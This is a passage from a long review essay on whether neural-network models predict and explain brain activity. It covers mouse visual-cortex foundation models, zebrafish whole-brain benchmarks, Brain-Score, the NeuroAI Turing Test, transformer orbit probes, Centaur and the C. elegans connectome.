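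They also ran experiments on the network's simulated neurons and checked the results in three real mice. Among the 11% of neurons most strongly tuned to the angle of an edge, the simulated and real preferred angles differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43% of the neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees. So for tuned neurons, a physiologist could probably run many classical experiments on the model and reserve mice for other work.

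The readout weights also carried some information about anatomy, although the network was trained without anatomical data. Using only these weights, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a cell was in 68% of the time, against 25% by chance, and which of 11 types the cell was 32% of the time, against 9% by chance. Different cell types lie at different depths, and image clarity varies with depth, so the classifier might just have been detecting depth. But Wang and colleagues found that the weights improved its predictions even when it was also given each cell's depth.

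The study supports Sutton up to a point. Removing the modules for eye position and behaviour lowered the score by only 2.3% and 2.8% respectively, whereas the researchers name the larger dataset as the main source of improvement. But one piece of built-in knowledge mattered more than these modules. The researchers used a measure of error suited to neural responses, which vary more as they get larger, and replacing it with ordinary squared error lowered the score by 9.6%.

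The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* cites evidence that neurons often act through collective patterns spread across a population, which could explain why a network trained on eight mice would work on a ninth. In the motor cortex of monkeys and mice, for instance, all the neurons seem to take part in both preparing a movement and carrying it out, but in different patterns. Researchers can recover these patterns from different subsets of neurons and find similar ones in other animals doing the same thing. If that is right, a large network can learn the shared patterns once and then learn how each new animal's neurons take part in them. The patterns are often similar across related tasks too, but nobody can yet predict when they will be.

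Although the mouse model is accurate, it would be a poor guide to the effects of perturbations inside the cortex. The core supplies features to every simulated neuron, and no simulated neuron feeds into another. Deleting one therefore leaves the others unchanged, whereas silencing a real neuron can change the activity of the cells it connects to. Training on more videos would not fix this, because the model's design omits those connections. Serre and Pavlick likewise conclude that the matches with anatomy do not reveal how circuits in the cortex compute.

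Researchers have since started to study these networks themselves. *How Neural is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2025) measures how each unit in the mouse model responds over time to simple patterns, as a physiologist would. Zador mentions a paper in which researchers fitted a second network to one trained on calcium imaging, in order to find features that people could interpret, and he notes the irony that we need scientific models of our scientific models.

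### A whole brain at once

The mouse model covers part of one sensory system. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) poses the broader problem of predicting the activity of almost every neuron in a larval zebrafish's brain. These larvae are transparent and are the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record the whole brain cell by cell.

The benchmark uses recordings from one six-day-old fish, with its head fixed and its tail free. For two hours, the fish saw nine kinds of visual stimulus in a virtual environment. In one, stripes drifted forward beneath the fish, which swam as if against a current. The researchers changed how strongly each burst of swimming affected the stripes, and the fish adjusted its effort. A microscope scanned the brain about once every 0.9 seconds, and software identified 71,721 neurons. A model receives either about 4 seconds or about 4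 minutes of this activity and must predict roughly the next 30 seconds. Its score is the average gap between predicted and recorded activity, so lower is better.

Lueckmann and colleagues included two baselines that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. Most stimuli repeat, so the other predicts each neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats.

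Most of the trained models beat both baselines on average, but only 53 of 120 training runs beat the average response to earlier repeats when given 4 seconds of activity and asked to predict the furthest point. With 4 minutes of activity, the models did better, and four of the five designs performed about equally well. One of those four was a simple network that predicts each neuron's activity from its own past activity, using the same rule for all 71,721 neurons. Letting a similar network combine information across neurons brought no clear gain.

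That result gives some reason to doubt that predicting activity will reveal how a circuit works. A model that looks at one neuron at a time cannot have learned how neurons affect one another, but it predicted about as well as models that could have. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the other models were poor at using information from so many neurons. The data had about nine times as many neurons as time points, which would make relationships between neurons hard to learn. With only 4 seconds of input, a model that worked directly on the three-dimensional video predicted best, particularly for the very next scan, so the others may have missed useful information.

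The researchers also kept one of the nine conditions out of training altogether. A model that relied on information about the stimulus did badly on that condition, because its training data did not include that stimulus. The benchmark covers only one fish, so it can't test whether what a model learns would carry over to another animal. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because some of the brain's activity is random or depends on smells and other influences that the experimenters did not control. The team is also tracing the same fish's connectome, the wiring between its neurons, which future models will be able to use.

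### Networks trained on tasks instead of brains

A network can model the brain without being trained on brain data. Researchers train it to do something an animal does, such as recognising the object in a photograph, and then compare its internal units with recorded neurons. If the two match, the neurons may respond as they do because recognising objects requires features like these. A network fitted directly to recordings may predict the neurons' responses well, but it doesn't provide this kind of explanation.

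This approach became popular after researchers found that networks which were better at recognising objects also predicted neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys better. IT is a late stage of the visual pathway and important for recognising objects. Brain-Score, a platform that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, turned this comparison into a public ranking. For IT, the procedure is roughly as follows:

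1. Experimenters show monkeys a large set of images of objects, repeating each image many times, and record every neuron's average response.
2. They run the same images through the network and record the activity of the units in one of its layers.
3. Using most of the images, a program fits a linear map from the units to each neuron. The predicted response is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + b, where each u is the activity of one unit and the program chooses the weights w and the constant b.
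4. The program predicts the neurons' responses to the remaining images and correlates these predictions with the recordings. It repeats this with different images held back.
5. It corrects for how consistently each neuron responds to the same image, and takes the median over neurons as the network's score. Brain-Score then averages this with scores for other brain areas and for behaviour.

The map is linear because a flexible enough map could predict IT neurons from the raw pixels, and the score would then depend little on the network being tested. But even a linear map can ignore units it doesn't need, so a network can score well when only a small share of its features resemble anything in IT.

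The choice of held-out data matters as well. Gifford, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*, used a similar linear map to predict functional MRI scans, which measure brain activity through blood oxygen, from four people watching films and television. Entrants could train on six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films. The organisers' baseline model reached an average correlation of 0.20 on a seventh season of *Friends*, and 0.09 on films of other kinds. Other models scored higher, but the baseline results show how much testing on familiar material can overstate a model's accuracy. The organisers chose the winners only by their scores on the unfamiliar films.

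Task training also seems to suit some animals better than others. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* reports that one study in mice found little benefit in starting from networks pretrained on computer-vision tasks, and that the leading model learned directly from neural data. One possible reason is that mice use their vision for tasks unlike naming photographs.

### Why a high score may not explain much

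In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Drew Linsley and colleagues found that, among modern networks, higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, went with worse predictions of IT neurons. If recognising objects is what shapes IT, the predictions should have kept improving with accuracy. Recordings that showed which parts of an image drove the neurons suggested that they got worse because the networks relied on different visual features from those in IT, and this mismatch grew as accuracy rose.

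When Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the parts of an image that matter to people, the trade-off between accuracy and fit to IT went away. So the problem seems to be less the training itself than what the networks were trained to do. But the extra guidance came from people, and Sutton expects scale to make that kind of help unnecessary.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete raise a different problem in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), using the example of grid cells. These neurons fire when an animal reaches any of a set of places laid out in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Other researchers had trained networks to track their position from their own movements and found units that behaved like grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete question whether this shows that grid cells are for tracking position, and that any good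 solution to that task would contain them.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to track position, but few of those developed grid-like units. Whether the units appeared depended heavily on how the researchers encoded position in the output the network had to learn. In the networks that developed them, each output unit responded most strongly at one place, with a ring of suppression around it, and the widths had to be right. Researchers who already know about grid cells can keep adjusting such details until grid-like units appear. A match found this way shows little about what the task requires, because the researchers chose the details that produced it.

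Brain-Score could not have caught this mistake, because it would score a network higher for containing grid-like units whether they arose from the task or from a convenient choice of output. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary such choices and check whether the grid-like units still appear, as Schaeffer and colleagues did.

### Do hard tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend task-trained networks in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, which they call the contravariance principle. Many systems can sort four points into two classes, but far fewer can recognise thousands of kinds of object from any angle, in any light and against any background. If a brain and a network can both do this with limited resources, they are more likely to have reached similar solutions. On this view,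 researchers who want to learn about brains should avoid toy tasks and train networks on the hardest tasks that animals can do.

This principle applies to grid cells. Nearly any reasonable network can learn to track its position in a small simulated room, which suggests that the task has many solutions and that most need not contain grid cells. A harder version, perhaps with many environments and noisy senses, might have fewer solutions, but someone would have to show that it does.

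The results for IT are harder to reconcile with the principle. Classifying ImageNet more accurately is surely a harder task, but the networks that did it became less like IT. Cao and Yamins's defenders can reply that a brain has to do much more than classify photographs, and has to do it with far fewer examples and little energy. A very large network trained on vast numbers of images has none of these constraints, so it may use solutions that an animal can't. The principle would then hold only when the network's task and limits are roughly the same as the animal's. That is a reasonable position, but it means that researchers need to know a good deal about the animal before they can trust the argument, and training first was appealing partly because it let them put this off. Serre and Pavlick see the same difficulty in the difference between scaling and evolution, and suggest starting from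 biologically grounded designs.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Another reply to the critics is that the scores have lacked a proper standard. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this idea to a model's internal activity. A model would pass if its behaviour and internal activity differed from an animal's no more than those of two animals differ from each other.

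To run the test, researchers choose a measure M of how far apart two sets of responses are. They calculate M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of animals i and j, and M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) between the model m and each animal. They then use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of distances could come from the same distribution. The model passes if the two sets do not differ significantly and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

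A model's score should be judged against how well one animal's brain predicts another's. Suppose a network explains 60% of what is repeatable in a monkey's responses, and a second monkey's brain explains 65%. The network is then nearly as good a model of the first monkey as another monkey is, even though it leaves 40% unexplained. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of this animal-to-animal level on a classic set of IT recordings and in the mouse visual cortex. They also come close to it in the rodent entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found. Models fall far short in a region of monkey frontal cortex, and in human hearing they are still clearly below the person-to-person level. No model yet behaves enough like an animal or a person to pass for a whole brain.

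Feather and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers need new datasets more than small gains on old ones. They also use the test to answer Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers, who had argued that networks predict IT largely because they process the backgrounds of images. Feather and colleagues respond that IT itself carries information unrelated to the object's category, so a good model of IT should carry it too.

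A model can pass the test because there is too little data to show that it fails. Many monkey studies use only two animals. That gives at most two distances between animals and two between the model and an animal, and a rank test on four numbers cannot reach the usual 5% significance level however bad the model is. The verdict then depends on the second condition and is based on very little evidence.

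A model could also match an animal's activity but produce it in a different way. Serre and Pavlick argue that even if a "digital twin", a model meant to stand in for a particular brain, is indistinguishable from the original, it has only met a standard of prediction. The NeuroAI Turing Test allows a stricter comparison because researchers can choose the measure. They could silence the same cells in several animals, silence the corresponding units in the model, and compare what changes. The current mouse model could not pass such a test, because silencing one of its neurons changes none of the others.

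## Does better prediction come at the cost of explanation?

A network can predict neurons' activity well without explaining it, as the studies of IT cortex and grid cells showed. Some researchers make the stronger claim that making a model more accurate requires giving up some explanation. This could mean that the more accurate model is false, or that it is true but too complicated to follow. The evidence for these two versions is quite different.

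### How a false model can predict better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates two uses of a statistical model. In explanatory modelling, researchers use the model to test a causal theory, so they want its form to match the theory. In predictive modelling, they want good guesses about new observations and can use whatever form provides them. The two uses can conflict because of how prediction errors arise. For a new observation with known inputs x, the expected squared error is:

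expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Y is the value to predict, and f̂ is the fitted model. The first term is noise, which remains even if the model is correct and perfectly estimated. Bias is the gap between the true expected value and the model's average prediction over many samples, and it comes from giving the model the wrong form. The last term, estimation variance, measures how much the prediction would vary from sample to sample. Someone testing a theory tries to keep the bias small, while someone who only wants predictions tries to minimise the sum of the last two terms and will accept some bias if the variance falls by more.

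With little data, a false model can predict better than a true one. Suppose a neuron's response depends on two independent influences, x₁ and x₂, each with a variance of 1. The coefficient of x₂ is only 0.1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. Leaving out x₂ makes the model false and adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 to the expected squared error, however much data there is. Keeping x₂ means estimating its coefficient, which adds about 1/n with n observations. With 20 observations that is about 0.05, so the false model predicts better. With 1,000 it is 0.001, so the true model does. The two models predict equally well at about 100 observations.

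Shmueli gives the general condition under which leaving out q influences improves prediction:

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here σ² is the noise variance. The right-hand side is the part of the omitted influences' effect that the remaining ones cannot reproduce, squared and summed over the sample. In the example it is about 0.01n, which again gives a break-even point of 100 observations. If x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, x₁ could reproduce most of x₂'s effect, and the false model would predict better until about 530 observations. Noisier data would also raise the break-even point.

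So a better prediction score doesn't show that a model is truer, at least in small samples. Del Giudice (2024) similarly notes that predictive methods often beat classical statistical procedures on new data, even though only the classical procedures aim to represent causes correctly. This differs from the trade-off people fear from large networks, because the false model in the example is the simpler one, and its advantage disappears as data accumulates.

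### Understanding a model and understanding a brain

Large networks raise a different concern because they are far more complicated than the models they replace. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018) illustrates this concern with decoders, programs that work out an intended arm movement from activity in the motor cortex. The population vector algorithm of 1986 assumes that each neuron fires most for one preferred direction and less for others, following a cosine curve, and that the preferred directions are evenly spread. It combines the neurons' preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire faster. Chirimuuta explains that neuroscientists now think both assumptions are false, but this kind of simple linear decoder remained in use for nearly three decades. Later decoders based on recurrent neural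 networks are more accurate and much harder to follow.

Chirimuuta borrows a test of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculations. The population vector passes easily, because anyone can see that more firing from neurons that prefer leftward movements will shift the predicted movement to the left. Nobody can reason about the recurrent network this way. Chirimuuta argues that writing out all its equations would not help much, because there would be too many terms and they would be nonlinear. She concludes that neuroscientists lose understanding as they gain accuracy.

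In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, the philosophers Crook and Kästner accept that the more accurate of two models may be harder to understand, but deny that neuroscientists therefore end up understanding less about the brain. They reject Chirimuuta's premise that how easy a model is to understand determines how much it can help people understand the brain. In their view, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it and say how to control it. Crook and Kästner think people can acquire these abilities from many sources, including a complicated network that somebody has analysed.

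The history of the population vector supports Crook and Kästner on this point. The algorithm was always easy to understand, yet neuroscientists still disagree about what neurons in the motor cortex represent. Some of its success also came from the brains of the people using it. When a person uses the algorithm to control a cursor in real time, the brain compensates for the error caused by assuming that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread. Chirimuuta could reply with her general view that useful idealisations often give more understanding than literal truths do, but she would then need to explain why this idealisation left such a basic question open.

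Crook and Kästner's argument holds only if analysing the network is feasible. Until someone does the analysis, a complicated network gives us predictions and little else. Whether greater accuracy means less understanding therefore depends on how good the available methods of analysis are, which can change.

### When the best predictor has the wrong features

Analysing a trained network helps explain a brain only if the features it reveals belong to the brain. Genkin and Engel (2020) checked this in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, using artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

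Genkin and Engel described neural activity as a ball rolling over a landscape under random jolts. The ball's position determines how often the neurons fire, and the valleys are states in which activity tends to settle. They chose a landscape, used it to generate artificial spikes, and had a program reconstruct the landscape from the spikes by repeated correction. Partway through training, the program's landscape closely matched the true one, but as training continued, it developed extra features that fitted random details of that sample.

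Researchers normally guard against this by choosing the model that best predicts held-out data. Here, the scores on held-out spikes barely changed as the extra features appeared, so many different landscapes predicted almost equally well. Because the held-out spikes were also noisy, which landscape scored best was partly a matter of luck. The best predictor matched the truth in some samples but had extra features in others. Tatiana Engel told the magazine Nautilus that such models can have features "that are not present in the system at all".

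The cause is again a shortage of data. Genkin and Engel's program reliably recovered the true landscape when it received fresh spikes at every step of training, but the problem was substantial with realistic amounts of data. To fix this, they fit separate samples, compared landscapes of equal complexity, and kept the features that appeared each time, because features produced by noise differ from sample to sample. They tried this on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where activity switches between vigorous and faint firing. The best predictors from different parts of the data differed, but the consistent landscapes had two valleys, which suggests that the activity jumps between two states instead of fluctuating around one. The consistent landscapes predict almost as accurately as the best predictors, so this is less a trade-off than a failure of the prediction score to identify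 the true landscape.

### Accurate orbits and inconsistent forces

Physicists know what explains planetary orbits, so orbits allow a similar check on a large transformer. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler accurately described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived them from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained only to predict positions would learn anything like Newton's mechanics.

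They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions either weekly or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that their transformer, which had 109 million parameters, could predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999). It could also generate long orbits accurately.

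To find out what lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues devised an "inductive bias probe". Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns to others when the data fit many. Under Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next, and together they make up the system's state. A physicist who saw a few values of some new quantity would try to relate it to the state. The probe tests whether the network does something similar:

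1. The researchers invent a quantity that is a weighted sum of the components of the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. They train a copy of the network on those examples and record what it predicts for other orbits.
3. They repeat this with new quantities until they have 100 retrained copies.
4. For each pair of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, they calculate I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))²], where m is a retrained copy and E is the average over all of them. Inputs in similar states should receive similar predictions, so I should be close to zero.
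5. They compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

The network did poorly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity. The law gives the force between a star and a planet as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law implied by its predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar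 systems gave five different laws, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The oracle produced the correct law in all five samples, so the data were good enough for a learner that used the right state.

Vafa and colleagues largely met one possible objection, that the test was unfair because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. A network that sees only the path cannot work out the planet's mass, and without the mass it cannot work out the force. They gave the network two force values from each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the law it implied was still wrong.

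Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. Networks trained on lists of moves chose legal moves at least about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained them further to reproduce the board, the networks often put some pieces in the wrong place but still got the set of legal moves right. Predicting the next move doesn't require distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves, so training did little to make the networks do so. The orbit network probably failed for a similar reason, since one can extend an ellipse without calculating a force. This was a practical drawback in Othello, where networks that did worse on the probe also did worse when they had to learn new facts about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

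### Three changes to the orbit network

The failure depended on how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues made three changes to the setup.

Liu and colleagues first gave their own network continuous coordinates instead of bins, because a network trained on bins starts with no information about which ones are next to each other and has to learn this for all 7,000. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, Liu and colleagues could read a bin's position from the internal values only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map could hardly have calculated a force that depends on distance.

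Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. The network bases each prediction on its previous ones, so small errors in continuous coordinates accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from such errors. Continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

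The network still learned ellipses. With 100 past positions as input, its internal values encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). So the researchers made a third change, letting the network use only the two most recent positions. These are enough in Newton's mechanics, because they show where a planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, and the force determines the rest. The network then encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

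The networks with longer inputs still predicted the orbits better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which does less damage to an ellipse fitted through many points than to a force calculated from two. The networks with shorter inputs lost accuracy because 98 positions were thrown away, not because they used Newton's law, so the result doesn't show a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, though it looks like one. A physicist would use all 100 positions to estimate the planet's position and velocity, and then apply the law.

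This reply doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. It shows that the force can be read from the network's internal values, but they asked whether a network would use such information when learning a new task. The new orbits were also simpler, with one planet and the same gravitational strength every time, so there were no masses to work out. And Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. Schaeffer and colleagues raised a similar objection to the work on grid cells, where the researchers' choices helped produce the match. But the assumption that the next moment depends only on the recent past is much more general than a law of gravity. Researchers could reasonably try it on a system they don't yet understand, although they would have to know what to look for inside the network, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

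### Centaur and human choices

The same dispute has arisen over human behaviour. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature* as a "foundation model of human cognition". They had compiled a dataset, Psych-101, of individual choices from 160 psychology experiments. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, it contains 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as repeatedly choosing between options with unknown payouts. They wrote out each experiment as text, including the participant's earlier choices, and further trained an existing large language model to predict the next choice.

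Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique of the work. It also predicted well for participants outside its training data and for modified versions of the tasks. Binz and colleagues see a model that can predict and simulate behaviour in any domain as an important step towards a unified theory of cognition.

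The critique calls Psych-101 a valuable resource, but its title makes clear what the critics think is missing. Serre and Pavlick summarise tests by other critics. In some well-known experiments, Centaur's choices often differed from people's. In another test, the critics removed the information about the task, and in some cases Centaur still predicted accurately by using regularities in the sequence of choices. For example, if a participant has tended to repeat the last choice, a model can guess the next one without knowing the options. Serre and Pavlick call such strategies fundamentally incompatible with human decision-making. That seems a little strong, because people do sometimes repeat a choice out of habit. But the test shows that a high score is a poor measure of how far Centaur has taken the task into account.

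Live Science asked Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, about one of these critical studies but had received no reply by publication. Their paper already contains part of a defence, because they used Centaur to improve a model that people can read. An initial comparison of simple models had suggested that participants in one experiment added up all the evidence, weighted by its importance. Binz and colleagues then applied scientific regret minimisation, which uses an accurate model to find choices that a simple model gets wrong but could have predicted. This led them to a new simple model, in which people combine several rules of thumb. They estimated a 0.83 probability that it described more participants than any of its rivals.

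This is how Crook and Kästner would expect an opaque model to contribute to understanding, and it works even if Centaur's processing is nothing like a person's. But if some of Centaur's accuracy comes from habits in the sequence of choices, some of the errors it reveals will be failures to model those habits.

### Predictions that survive an intervention

The rule that Povinelli's chimpanzees followed predicted well until he turned the tube over. A causal explanation should still predict well after someone intervenes in the system, and Crook and Kästner count knowing how to intervene as part of understanding. This is another way that a rule can predict accurately without explaining, which Shmueli describes as the difference between causation and association.

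Suppose neuron A drives neuron B, which drives neuron C. B's activity equals A's plus noise, and C's equals B's plus noise. Both kinds of noise have a variance of 1. A rule that predicts B from its cause, A, has an average squared error of 1. The best rule that uses both A and C predicts that B's activity is halfway between theirs, and its error is 0.5. C helps predict B, even though it has no effect on B, because B affects C. More data will not change this result, so the less causal rule stays more accurate as long as nobody intervenes on the neurons.

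Now an experimenter silences C, holding it at zero. The rule based on A alone still has an error of 1. The rule that uses C now always predicts that B's activity is half of A's, and its error rises to 1.25.

Statisticians can use this in reverse to look for causes, an approach called invariant prediction. They collect data under many conditions, including interventions on anything except the variable they want to predict, and look for a rule that stays the same throughout. Here, only the rule based on A would do so. But if no experimenter ever interferes with C, both rules hold up equally well, and the one that uses C does better on an ordinary test with held-out recordings.

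A researcher who knows the whole chain from A to C doesn't have to choose between the rules. She can use C as evidence while it is left alone and ignore it once someone has silenced it, so knowing the causes doesn't make her predictions less accurate in either situation.

### Carrying a theory to a new domain

Interventions change the system under study, but a good theory can also apply to other systems. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes this argument for compression in an essay for The Transmitter. He concedes that the public does not fund science for the pleasure of understanding. The main US agencies for medical and basic research have a combined budget of more than $50 billion, about 250 times that of the national arts endowment. He thinks most people would probably be content with opaque models if they produced drugs and ways to suppress seizures.

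He answers that compact theories lead to results their authors were not looking for. Drift-diffusion models, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice, began as descriptions of how people make simple perceptual judgements. They later explained why some single neurons gradually increase their firing before a decision. The finding that cells in the visual cortex respond to edges led to the idea of a hierarchy of feature detectors, which inspired convolutional networks. Zador reads the orbit experiment in the same way, arguing that a network without the law of gravity could predict points of light in the sky but could never be used to send a rocket to the Moon.

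Boyden and Körding cite the same discovery about edges as one that did little to make the next discovery easier. Convolutional networks are good evidence for Zador, although they took decades to arrive and helped engineers first. Zador also cites only successes, and a compact theory can be false, as Watson's theory about holes in RNA was.

Zador's account of astronomy also leaves out Kepler. He writes that predictions of the planets barely improved when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's ancient system of circles upon circles, but Kepler's ellipses had made those predictions much more accurate before Newton. Newton's law also covered the pull of the planets on one another. In 1846 astronomers used it to find Neptune by working out what was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. So the more compact theory did eventually predict better, mostly in cases that Kepler's ellipses did not cover.

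### Where a real trade-off remains

Much of the apparent conflict between prediction and explanation comes from how researchers compare models. In small samples, models that leave out weak influences tend to predict better, and luck can decide which of several good predictors ranks first. More data reduces both effects. When test conditions resemble those in the training data, models that use any association, causal or not, have an advantage. Researchers can expose reliance on non-causal associations by intervening on the system and checking whether the predictions still hold.

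Neither removes the tradeoff that arises when a neuron depends on many weak influences. If the neuron described earlier had 100 independent influences, each with a coefficient of 0.1, leaving out one would add 0.01 to the expected error. Leaving out all of them would add 1, doubling the error from noise alone, and even unlimited data would not reduce this added error. If much of what neurons do depends on many weak influences like these, any theory short enough for a person to hold in mind will predict worse than a large network. Chirimuuta would then be right about any single model.

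Researchers can still keep both models and use each for what it does well. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, and suggests using the best available predictor as a benchmark for theories. A theory that predicts almost as well as the benchmark probably has little left to explain, while a large gap leaves room for a discovery. The size of the gap doesn't show what is missing, though, which could be an undiscovered principle or a hundred weak influences. Some of the gap may not come from a missing cause at all, as with the advantage of the rule that used neuron C.

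## Can the wiring of a worm's nervous system predict its activity?

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the easiest animal in which to test the bottom-up strategy. Biologists have had a map of the synapses between its 302 neurons since 1986. Every worm has the same neurons in roughly the same places, so each neuron has a name, such as AVJR. According to *Neural Interactome*, a paper on simulating the worm's nervous system, more than 75% of the connections recur from one animal to the next. Researchers can therefore stimulate the same neuron in dozens of worms and combine the results, which they can't do in the mouse cortex.

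Varshney and colleagues (2011) suggested in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that a wiring diagram is probably necessary to understand a nervous system but may not be enough. Later experiments provide evidence on both points.

Researchers who filmed the worm's brain used to have trouble identifying the glowing cells. In 2021 Eviatar Yemini and his colleagues published a colour code for the worm's neurons, which let them compare recordings of identified cells with the connectome. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that they found no correlation between the two, and that an independent team got the same result a year later. But these recordings covered only neurons that happened to be active, and correlations are poor evidence of which neurons affect which, so researchers had to stimulate neurons to find that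 out.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how stimulating one neuron affects others in the worm's head, which contains 188 of its neurons. They held each worm still but awake under a microscope, switched on one neuron with a light pulse of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and filmed the calcium in the others. They repeated this every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, choosing each neuron mostly at random. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of stimulated and recorded neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head.

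A pair counted as "functionally connected" if the second neuron responded consistently enough to rule out chance, and as "functionally non-connected" if it consistently failed to respond. Many pairs met neither standard. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed the strict test for a connection, so the atlas gives a minimum number of connections.

Neurons joined by a synapse were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between neurons grew. Yet a large share of directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected. Among functionally connected pairs, the shortest wired route averaged 2.1 steps, so signals often either passed through other neurons or travelled outside the wiring.

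The added genes made these worms sluggish. Before the experimenters immobilised them, they crawled at about 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Their neurons may also signal differently.

### Why the wiring diagram predicted so little

Randi and colleagues simulated the network to see what responses the wiring should produce. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and estimated from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They used common assumptions for the timing and other properties of the neurons. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and let the signal spread along every path.

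Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, R² was below 0, so predicting the average measured response for every pair would have been more accurate.

One problem is that neither the wiring nor gene expression reliably shows what a connection does. For instance, the neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY through the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. So Randi and colleagues used a program to find the strength of each connection, and whether it excites or inhibits, that best matched their measurements, using only connections in the connectome. The match improved but was still poor.

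The researchers therefore looked for signals that bypass synapses. Neurons also release peptides and other chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. A mutation in the gene *unc-31* impairs this release. In 18 worms with such a mutation, a smaller proportion of neuron pairs was functionally connected than in ordinary worms, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better.

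The neuron RID shows the effect most clearly. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

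Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs that were functionally connected in ordinary worms and functionally non-connected in the mutants. They found 53, with signals about as fast as those between other pairs. In these pairs, peptides seem to do the same job as a synapse within seconds, and sometimes in less than one, although they were known for slowly adjusting how excitable neurons are. The 53 pairs are a lower bound, because the search would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses.

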